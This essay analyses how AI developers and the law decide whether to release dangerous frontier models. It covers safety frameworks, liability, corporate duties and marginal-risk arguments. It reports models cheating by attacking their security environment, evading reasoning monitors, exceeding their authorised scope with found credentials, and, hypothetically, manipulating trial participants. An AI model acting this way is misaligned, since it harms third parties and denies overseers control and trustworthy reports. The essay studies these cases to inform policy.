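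Meta rates the risk as Critical if continuing to develop the model could contribute substantially to a threat scenario, or if releasing it could make possible a threat scenario that would otherwise be impossible and there is no way to reduce the danger in the planned form of release. Meta will then continue development only if it can reduce the risk to the Moderate level.

Meta's staff record a model's expected benefits when they plan a release, but those benefits do not affect these ratings or raise the limits. Cost does affect one safeguard, because Meta promises tight control of access to the weights of Critical models only as far as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The "commercially practicable" condition resembles Keating's feasibility rule. Meta does not qualify the controls for High models in this way, so its promise is weaker for the more dangerous models.

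Meta's framework might not protect the water company's customers, depending on how Meta defined a class of organisation. One of the framework's scenarios is an attack that causes large-scale casualties at an organisation whose security is typical of its class. A water company without security staff may be typical of small utilities but worse protected than most water companies. If Meta compared it with all water companies, it could conclude that the attack fell outside the scenario, even though criminals are most likely to choose a poorly protected utility.

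Meta and OpenAI both limit their frameworks to harms whose effects are immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta says it handles gradual harms through other processes. But it counts large-scale fraud and scams as catastrophic outcomes, so separate losses can together qualify if an AI system causes enough of them.

Meta, which has published the weights of many models, says it would update a model's risk report if the model moved from a hosted service to an open release. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model anyone can download, set out a policy on withholding weights.

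### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which brought the largest jump in offensive ability reported in *The Oracle's Gambit*. It supplied the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

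Balancing harm against benefit explains this decision better than a simple limit on dangerous abilities. If Anthropic had considered only the harm the model could do, keeping it in-house would have looked safer. The company could gain much of the benefit by giving the model to chosen defenders first, while keeping it away from most attackers. Commey's baseline calculation also supports giving defenders this kind of head start.

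A threshold could have led to the same result, because vetting users reduces risk. But if the benefits to defenders turned out to be small, a company weighing risks against benefits would have little reason to accept even the risk of limited access, while one that only had to stay below a risk limit could continue the programme.

A developer with a duty to avoid disproportionate harm would also ask which groups the programme left out. The water company in the example would benefit if a participant repaired the software it uses. But if that software came from a small supplier outside the programme, the company's customers would still be exposed when attackers obtained a similar model. Anthropic could reduce this problem by choosing participants based on how many badly protected people depend on their software, rather than on their size or prominence.

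### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

There was strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), experts tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when somebody opened a web file. It also found a way for an ordinary user of the operating system to gain full control. In a separate test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in some browsers,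 the model discovered and used two others that nobody had reported.

The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Whether this satisfied the framework depends partly on whether the duty to halt began when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level or only when it confirmed that Astra had reached it.

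On 1 September, OpenAI said that the safeguards for such a model had to stop malicious users from developing attacks on well-protected critical systems, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took without permission. In the same post, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards met the framework's test for release. It had explained its stricter rules for training two weeks earlier, but because it published the requirements for release together with its conclusion, it lost much of the advantage of publishing a threshold in advance.

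OpenAI supported its verdict with several test results. In one set of tests, which used tricks to obtain forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate does not measure the probability of a severe attack. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors suspicious accounts, so the true chance could be much lower. To compare the risk with a numerical limit, OpenAI would need to estimate the combined effect of refusals, classifiers and account monitoring.

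The company also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

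However, one safeguard became weaker. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, and Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI takes this trend seriously, but notes that it mostly appeared when testers asked for it and that Astra broke security rules less often overall. In deciding to release the model, OpenAI therefore judged that better behaviour and stronger refusals made up for weaker monitoring.

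OpenAI committed substantial resources to reach that point. It estimated in August that its new monitoring during training and testing used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It then extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra whenever the model operates other software. This effort shows that OpenAI took the risk seriously, but not whether it stopped adding safeguards at the right point. Under ALARP, it would also have to justify each further safeguard it rejected.

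OpenAI kept Astra's most advanced cyber functions from ordinary users. It gave them first to a small group of testers and planned to extend access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It expected the safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses.

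Each rule affected a different part of the decision. Astra's abilities crossed a capability threshold, which obliged OpenAI to add safeguards. The company then applied a risk threshold that has no numerical value and decided that it could release the model. Balancing mattered most when OpenAI decided who could use which functions, because it had to compare the benefit to defenders with the chance that attackers would get the same help. A developer that only weighed benefits against harms could have released the advanced functions more widely if the benefit to defenders was large enough, even if the risk of severe harm remained considerable, but OpenAI's framework does not allow this.

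### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). For example, a model asked to repair one database might exceed its scope by using a password it had found to alter another. In November, OpenAI said it was holding GPT-6.1 Astra back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

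OpenAI's concern here was the model's behaviour. It had released GPT-6 Astra despite that model's Critical abilities, partly because Astra respected restrictions so consistently in tests. The 2025 framework requires safeguards that still work if a dangerous model tries to undermine them, but it sets no limit on how often a model may exceed its instructions. In August, OpenAI had said that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and that its new approach would go beyond the existing framework.

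The company explained the decision in terms of a "bar", which suggests a threshold that the model had to meet, but it also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. A model that gives up at every obstacle will rarely exceed its authority, but it will leave a lot of work unfinished. A model trained to be more persistent may get round restrictions to complete a task.

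An invented comparison shows why the difference matters. Suppose OpenAI can choose between two versions of a model and tests each on 10,000 tasks.

| Version | Tasks completed | Times it exceeds its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7,000 | 1 |
| Persistent | 9,000 | 10 |

With a limit of two violations per 10,000 tasks, OpenAI could release only the cautious version. The persistent version completes 2,000 more tasks and commits nine more violations, so someone weighing costs against benefits would prefer it if the average violation did less harm than about 222 completed tasks did good. The more valuable the tasks were, the more violations this approach would justify, including some that damaged the systems of people who had never used the model.

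OpenAI's conduct is more consistent with the bar, because it gave up a planned release instead of accepting the violations in exchange for a more capable product. But this is weak evidence that it was protecting third parties. Customers do not want a model that changes the wrong database either, so a company that cared only about its customers might have made the same decision. The delay was also less of a burden because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it has since introduced another model in the same series, GPT-6.1 Sol.

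### The frameworks side by side

The table compares the published frameworks. "Harms left out" means harms that do not trigger a framework's safeguards, although a company may deal with them in other ways.

| Framework | Trigger | Consequence | Role given to benefits | Harms left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A model reaches a stated level of ability | Anthropic must adopt the matching set of safeguards | None in the trigger or the required safeguards | Harms that are not catastrophic |
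| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | Regular risk reports, with capability thresholds for some dangers | Anthropic assesses and publishes the risk, and explains gaps in its safeguards | Benefits should exceed costs | Harms that are not catastrophic |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A model reaches the High or Critical level | Safeguards before release, and also during development if Critical | A reason for developing models, with no stated role in the test for release | Harms below thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars; gradual harms that people can remedy |
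| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A model reaches a critical capability level | A governance body must approve a safety case before general release | May influence how much risk the company accepts | Harms that are not severe |
| Meta, version 2 | A model could contribute substantially to a catastrophic scenario | Release only after safeguards reduce the risk to Moderate | Staff record them when planning, but they do not raise the limit | Gradual harms that people can remedy; harms already possible without general-purpose AI |

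## What the law requires of developers and their directors

Until 2026, no US state required developers to follow the safety frameworks they had written for themselves. California now does, and New York will from January 2027. Neither state prohibits companies from releasing models that are too dangerous, although legislators in both passed bills that would have. Developers must also obey older laws that apply to all businesses. A developer may have to compensate people its model injures, and its directors have duties under company law.

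### Reasonable care

To decide whether someone took the reasonable care that negligence law requires, a court may use something like the Hand formula to judge a single precaution, but it seldom decides whether the whole activity was worth its risk.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who runs somebody over in an SUV. A court would ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip justified the danger to others. Weil expects judges to treat AI the same way. If OpenAI did all the usual testing before a release and somebody then bypassed the safeguards to run a huge internet scam, OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

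Part of the reason is practical. An injured person has to identify something the defendant should have done differently and show that it would have prevented the injury. A court can compare a driver's speed with the limit, but it could not judge whether the trip was worth taking without knowing what everyone gained from it. To judge whether a model with 50 million users was worth releasing, a jury would have to value everything those users did with it.

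This gap can change whether a developer releases a model. Suppose the model in the invented example were worth only $4 a year to each user, or $200 million in total, and every available safeguard cost more than the harm it prevented. Releasing it would cause $260 million in expected harm, so a developer that weighed harms against benefits would withhold it. A developer liable only for negligence could release it and owe the water company's customers nothing.

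Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that following common practice is no defence if the whole industry is careless, although a reasonable developer need not adopt the latest research. Doctors and lawyers are held to an easier standard, called customary care, because experts in those fields often disagree. They are liable only if they depart from an established practice. Choi thinks this standard may suit AI while methods are changing so quickly. Under it, the water company's customers could hold a developer liable for a missing safeguard only if other developers already used it.

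The customers would also find it hard to prove their case. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. Courts also tend to treat a crime as a separate cause that relieves the developer of liability, unless the developer could have foreseen the crime. The safety frameworks may help victims on this point, because a company that has published a list of the attacks it fears can hardly claim that one of them was unforeseeable. However, some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse.

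Finally, nobody can sue for negligence until an injury has happened. Choi notes that a driver who runs a red light and hits no one may get a ticket but owes no damages. Likewise, a customer whose yearly risk of death has just risen by 1 in 1,000 cannot sue for negligence over the added risk alone.

### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. US courts apply this rule to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers. Weil wants courts to add frontier AI development.

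When deciding whether an activity warrants strict liability, judges consider how great the danger is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. Very few companies build frontier models, and the possible harm is large, so the argument for strict liability is plausible. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that courts are reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities. Courts also usually decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its control. If judges applied that exception to AI, a developer that published its model's weights could escape strict liability, while one that hosted its model and could still shut it down might not.

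In the original water company example, strict liability changes who bears the loss but not which option is cheapest for the developer. The table is based on the assumptions that every victim's family can prove its claim and that courts award $13 million per death and use the Hand formula to judge negligence.

| Option | Developer's yearly cost under negligence | Developer's yearly cost under strict liability |
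|---|---|---|
| Release without the safeguard | $0 | $260 million in damages |
| Release with the safeguard | $300 million | $300 million, plus $13 million in damages |

Under either rule, the developer saves money by omitting the safeguard. Strict liability makes it compensate the families, which addresses the complaint that those who benefit never compensate those who are harmed. But twenty people still die each year, so someone who believes in a disproportionate-harm duty would not be satisfied. Strict liability makes a bigger difference when the model is worth only $4 to each user. The developer would then owe $260 million for a release worth $200 million to its users, and would have good reason to withhold the model.

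Weil answers the worry about innovation by arguing that if a model's benefits outweigh its risks, customers will pay enough to cover the damages. In the original example, each user would have to pay $5.20 more. This does not work for a company that gives its weights away, because it has no price to raise. Strict liability could deter such a company from releasing a model that would do more good than harm.

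Choi doubts strict liability for a different reason. Its main attraction is that it pushes companies to use what they know about preventing harm. If developers do not know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost, the rule only penalises them. Weil would regard that penalty as useful, since he thinks a developer without good enough safeguards may need to hold its model back until they improve. Choi agrees that people who think AI is not ready for public release should prefer strict liability.

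Legislators could impose strict liability without waiting for judges. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill, published in July, that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm would mean at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, at least $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Lawyers could add up the harm over any 12 months rather than trace it to one event.

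Twenty deaths a year would fall short of the first figure, but the water company's customers might still qualify because the attack was on essential infrastructure. They could sue as a group and recover full damages from any one of the developers that contributed to the model. That developer could not argue that its model had "acted on its own" or use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms that built products on the model.

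For five years after publishing a model's weights, a developer would be liable under the bill for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model, including harm from versions that other people had altered. This would close the liability gap for models that have left their developer's control. It would also make open release a serious financial risk for any company, even one that had tested its model well.

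No company can pay for a large enough disaster, so Weil would also have courts award punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, has trouble recruiting people honestly and manipulates them into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The court would order the company to compensate them, and to pay more because the system's deceit showed that it could have caused a far greater disaster. Weil accepts that this works only if near misses are common. The largest harm that punitive damages could cover is the largest insurable loss multiplied by the number of near misses per catastrophe, so covering a harm 1,000 times that loss would take 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened.

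### Two bans on dangerous releases

Negligence and strict liability both leave the developer free to release a model, but *SB 1047*, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have prohibited a developer from making a covered model available "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It would also have barred the developer from using such a model internally, except to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law.

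Anthropic opposed an earlier version of the bill. According to Weil, the company wanted the law to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Under that approach, developers would share liability if a catastrophe occurred and their safety plans had fallen short of best practice. Weil replied that best practice in such a young field may not be good enough. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

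New York briefly went further. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on the condition that lawmakers amend it. Under the version she signed then, no large developer could deploy a frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, contains no such ban, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Lawmakers also removed a yearly independent audit and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

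It is unclear whether either ban would have protected the water company's customers. The word "unreasonable" comes from negligence law. A court applying the Hand formula could have found the release reasonable even without the safeguard, while a court following Keating would probably have found it unreasonable. Both bills set harm thresholds, but judges would have had to decide where the threshold lay, and some might have done so by balancing costs and benefits.

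### What California and New York require now

California replaced the vetoed bill with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before they make a new frontier model available, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Some of these duties apply only to the largest companies. A State Assembly committee wanted yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

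New York's amended law is very similar and takes effect a year later. Both states define catastrophic risk in the same way. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* describes it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

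- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk determines only what a company has to assess and report. A company does not break the law by creating such a risk. The definition is also narrow. In the water company example, the criminals direct the attack themselves, so the model does not act without human oversight. Unless a court decided that poisoned water was a chemical weapon, the attack might not count as a catastrophic risk even if it killed all 20,000 customers at once. If the customers died in separate incidents, it would not count whatever the court decided.

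The states do require developers to follow their own safety frameworks. In New York, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards before a release. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that violates its framework or makes a materially misleading statement about it. If a company's framework promised never to release a certain kind of model without adequate safeguards, the company would now break the law by releasing one without them.

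But the company can change the promise. If it does, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within thirty days, and the same rule would have applied if it had dropped a pledge to pause. Its lawyers may also advise it to keep the framework vague, so that it has fewer commitments to violate. The penalties are small. New York's maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million, or 0.3% of what users gain from the model in the invented example.

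The water company's customers cannot enforce the RAISE Act, because it gives private people no right to sue, but it leaves their other rights intact. If the developer had broken its own published rules before the attack, the customers could use that as evidence in a negligence case, and the published risk assessments would help them show what the developer knew.

New York still forbids one kind of release. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement naming its owners and contacts and paid a fee towards the regulator's costs. Meeting this condition does not depend on how dangerous the model is.

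### Europe's requirement to define acceptable risk

European Union law comes closer to setting a risk threshold. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious dangers to public health and safety. Developers can show they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025. The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

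A company that signs the Code's chapter on safety must define in advance when a systemic risk is acceptable. It must describe measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on what the model can do, and leave a margin for error. It must then decide whether each risk is acceptable, and may go ahead only if all of them are. Unlike the American laws, the Code therefore makes release depend on a judgement about risk.

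The Code does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk. One company could choose an annual risk limit of 1 in 10,000 for any member of the public, and another could choose a list of dangerous abilities with no probabilities. A developer that wanted to release the water company model without the safeguard would have to write down a criterion that allowed the release, and European officials could challenge it. The AI Act also lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

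The table sorts the rules by what they do to a release.

| Rule | Status | Can it stop a release beforehand? | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | In force across the US | No | Take reasonable care, or pay for the harm |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Proposed in July 2026 | No | Pay for catastrophic harm, however careful it was |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Take reasonable care and follow a safety plan |
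| RAISE Act, original version | Amended in March 2026 | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Publish and follow a framework; report risks and incidents |
| RAISE Act, amended version | In force from January 2027 | Only if the developer has not filed its statement or paid its fee | Publish and follow a framework; report risks and incidents |
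| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes, if the risk fails the developer's own criteria | Define acceptable risk and apply the definition |

### Directors who must balance

All these rules apply to the company, but the people who approve a release also have duties as company directors. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, a form of company for businesses that want to pursue both profit and some wider good, and their directors' duties include balancing the two.

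The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of public benefit corporations to balance the shareholders' financial interests, "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation's conduct", and a public benefit named in the company's founding document. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

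If criminals used Anthropic's model to attack a water company, the water company's customers would clearly be materially affected, but under the next paragraph of the law, directors owe them no duty on that account. A director's decision satisfies her duties to her company and its shareholders if she was informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and did not choose something "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

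Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, so a 2% stake was worth $7.6 billion. Each of its seven co-founders appears to have owned slightly less than that, and would have needed another shareholder to join the suit. If the company's shares were listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth would be enough, so many more shareholders could sue.

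Critics think this balancing requirement does not constrain directors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports scholars' doubts that anyone could hold directors to account for sacrificing the interests of people the company affects. Those people cannot sue, and when shareholders sue, judges defer to the directors. This corporate form may also add little, since directors of an ordinary company can usually consider outsiders' interests with little legal risk.

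Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, adds that Delaware's courts have never said what the balance requires. He is also doubtful about OpenAI's declaration that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", because a duty to everyone on Earth is much harder to apply than a duty to one person. He compares it with a New York case in which a business partner secretly took a valuable lease for himself. The court could enforce his duty because he owed it to one particular partner and had to tell that partner about the lease.

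State attorneys general can do more than shareholders in OpenAI's case, because they supervise charities and a non-profit foundation controls the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated with OpenAI for months before allowing its restructuring in October 2025. They could intervene again if the foundation neglected its mission, but they would first have to decide that a disputed release was serious enough to justify a lawsuit.

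The law gives some protection to directors who want to be careful. If OpenAI's board withholds a profitable model because it might hurt people, shareholders who challenge the decision must show that no sensible person would have agreed with it, which will be very hard. But the same rule also protects a board that decides to release the model.

### Who controls the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines in detail the arrangements that both companies have added to Delaware's rules. OpenAI's founding document requires directors to consider only the mission, not profit, on questions of safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". A safety committee of the foundation can veto the company's decisions on those questions, and the foundation appoints the company's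 whole board.

This is stronger than ordinary balancing, because the directors may not weigh the shareholders' money against somebody's life. They may still weigh other people's benefits against that life. If "benefits all of humanity" means that the total benefit should be as large as possible, the directors could approve a release that gave users $1 billion and killed twenty people a year. If it means that every group should be better off, they could not approve that release. OpenAI's mission can support either the first reading, which amounts to balancing, or the second, which amounts to a disproportionate-harm duty.

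Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. As of April 2026, the trust had appointed four of the company's seven directors. Neither the trust nor the directors ever have to ignore profit. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without its members' consent, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". Anthropic has not said how large the majority must be, though its advisers say the required majority will grow over time.

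A board can have less power than its legal control suggests. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days after many employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such employees "superstakeholders", because they supply something the company cannot replace and own a share of its future profits. A board that wanted to withhold a valuable model might have to persuade them as well as the investors.

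### A directors' duty not to harm any class

Suppose directors had to vote on the release in the water company example. They study the estimates, have no personal interest, and approve a release without the safeguard because that option has the largest net gain. Many sensible people would agree, so the directors have met Delaware's standard. The customers have no claim against them, and the shareholders are unlikely to sue over a decision that saved the company $300 million.

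Legislators could instead make directors owe a duty to each class of people that a release endangers. The board would then have to consider the utility's customers separately and could not offset their losses with gains to users. If the duty required directors to compare the risk to each customer with the burden on each user, as Keating does, they would have to install the safeguard. The duty would also be easier to enforce than OpenAI's broader duty to humanity, because a judge can identify the utility's customers and work out what they could lose.

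The remedy would also have to change. The duty would prevent deaths only if customers, or an attorney general acting for them, could ask a court to stop the release before anyone was hurt. The judge would have to examine the decision itself, not just how carefully the directors had reached it. The judge would need access to confidential risk estimates and might have to rule quickly while the company's competitors went ahead with their own releases.

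Such a duty could easily make directors too cautious. They might face claims from many groups at once, and if they could lose their own savings, they would have a strong reason to refuse any release with a known danger. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting courts block or restrict a release but not award damages against individual directors.

Supporters of cost-benefit balancing would object more fundamentally that the duty covers only harm that the company imposes. Customers could sue the directors, but patients who would die without a treatment that the model made possible could not sue them for withholding the model. The law could restore some balancing by letting a board defend a release on the grounds that it prevented equally serious harm to others. This defense is consistent with Keating's view that similar harms may be traded against each other.

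### Guardians who override investors

Fried and Reiter give investors and regulators a reason to be wary of "guardians", their term for directors who put a mission above profit. Critics usually say that guardians will give in to commercial pressure, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much. Nobody can dismiss guardians, or reward them for serving the mission well, so they may harm both the investors and the mission.

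The main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company the rights to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the directors' decision had hurt investors and led to the sales they opposed.

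Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal. The directors apparently acted at least partly because they thought the mission required it, and they nearly destroyed the company. Altman then returned to run it, all but one of the original directors left, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start potential competitors.

Two cases are not much evidence, as Fried and Reiter partly acknowledge. They do not claim that guardians will always fail, and they say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society. The ice cream case also involved a political boycott, which has little in common with deciding whether a model is safe to release. Fried was also an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of these disputes.

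Their criticism applies less to a duty towards a class of people than to a general mission. They describe guardians as "agents without principals", people who act on behalf of others but answer only to themselves. Directors who owed a duty to a utility's customers would answer to those customers in court, where a judge could overrule them if they did too little. The duty would not give them a general licence to pursue their own idea of what is good for humanity. An investor could still object that the directors would be free to do too much, since a court enforcing the customers' rights would have no reason to stop a board from being more cautious than the duty required.

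Fried and Reiter's point about competition is harder to answer. If only one or two companies have guardians, they argue, others will rush to take the profitable opportunities those companies give up. The same would happen if one developer accepted a duty to the water company's customers and a rival released a similar model without a safeguard. Fried and Reiter also expect few companies to adopt guardians voluntarily after what happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Legislators who wanted directors to owe this duty would therefore have to impose it on every frontier developer, including ordinary companies that never promised to balance competing interests.

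## Risk compared with what

A developer that owes such a duty may reply that a rival is about to release a similar model. If criminals could use the rival's model instead, withholding its own would do little to protect the water company's customers. The strength of this reply depends on the baseline, which is the situation the developer compares with the world after it releases its model.

Cost-benefit balancing needs a baseline because benefits and harms are changes from some starting point, which somebody has to choose. A risk threshold also needs a baseline if it limits the risk that a release adds. Suppose today's models already cause five expected deaths a year among the 20,000 customers, and releasing the new model without the safeguard would raise the total to 25. Suppose also that a rival will release an equally dangerous model one month later, and that criminals need only one such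 model.

| Baseline | Expected deaths in the first year without the release | Deaths the release adds | Each customer's added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | 0 | 25 | 1 in 800 |
| Today's models | 5 | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A rival releases next month | 23.3 | 1.7 | 1 in 12,000 |

A limit of 1 in 10,000 on added risk would forbid the release under the first two baselines and permit it under the third. The customers' total risk after the release is 1 in 800 in every row.

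A developer should measure benefits against the same baseline as harms. If the rival's model, due next month, would serve users just as well, the developer's release gives them only one extra month of use, worth about $83 million instead of $1 billion. A developer that accounts for the rival's release when estimating harms but not benefits will greatly overstate the case for release.

### The marginal-risk argument

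*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for measuring marginal risk. It deals with models whose weights anyone can download. Researchers had warned that such models could write phishing emails or explain how to make a pathogen, but they often hadn't checked what people could already do with a search engine or a closed model. The paper proposes that anyone making such a claim should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and then show how much risk the open model adds. They should also consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state their assumptions.

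This method does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues thought open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. But they found that open image generators posed a considerable marginal risk by making it much easier to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The conclusion about software flaws applied to the models of early 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for a model like GPT-6 Astra.

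The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration adopted the marginal-risk approach in its July 2024 report on open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

Kapoor and colleagues compared open models with existing technology. AI companies now also compare their models with competitors' models, including unreleased ones. Some use the comparison to decide which safeguards they owe the public.

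### What companies promise if their competitors are careless

Anthropic's first policy promised safeguards regardless of what other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026) cites a "collective action problem" as the reason for changing that promise. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened.

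The latest version appears to be 3.4, from July 2026. Its appendix on competitors applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has such a model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
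- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall.

These promises leave out the case that worries people most, in which several companies are close together and one is careless. In that case Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are safe, so neither promise applies. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

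The appendix may soon matter because Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automating AI research, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met it. If a future model meets the threshold, Anthropic's duty to delay will depend on how close its competitors are and how safe they are.

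Anthropic has added some checks on arguments about competitors. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report by themselves, but the board and the company's independent trust must also approve it if marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to proceed. When the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. It promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. These rules make the argument harder to use casually, but they don't limit the total risk that Anthropic may accept.

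Under its shorter clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause. The clause may not last, because OpenAI is rewriting the framework.

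OpenAI's clause applies only after a competitor has released a model, so a rumoured release would not be enough. The clause allows OpenAI to weaken an existing requirement, whereas Anthropic's appendix sets out when the company must do more than its ordinary plans require.

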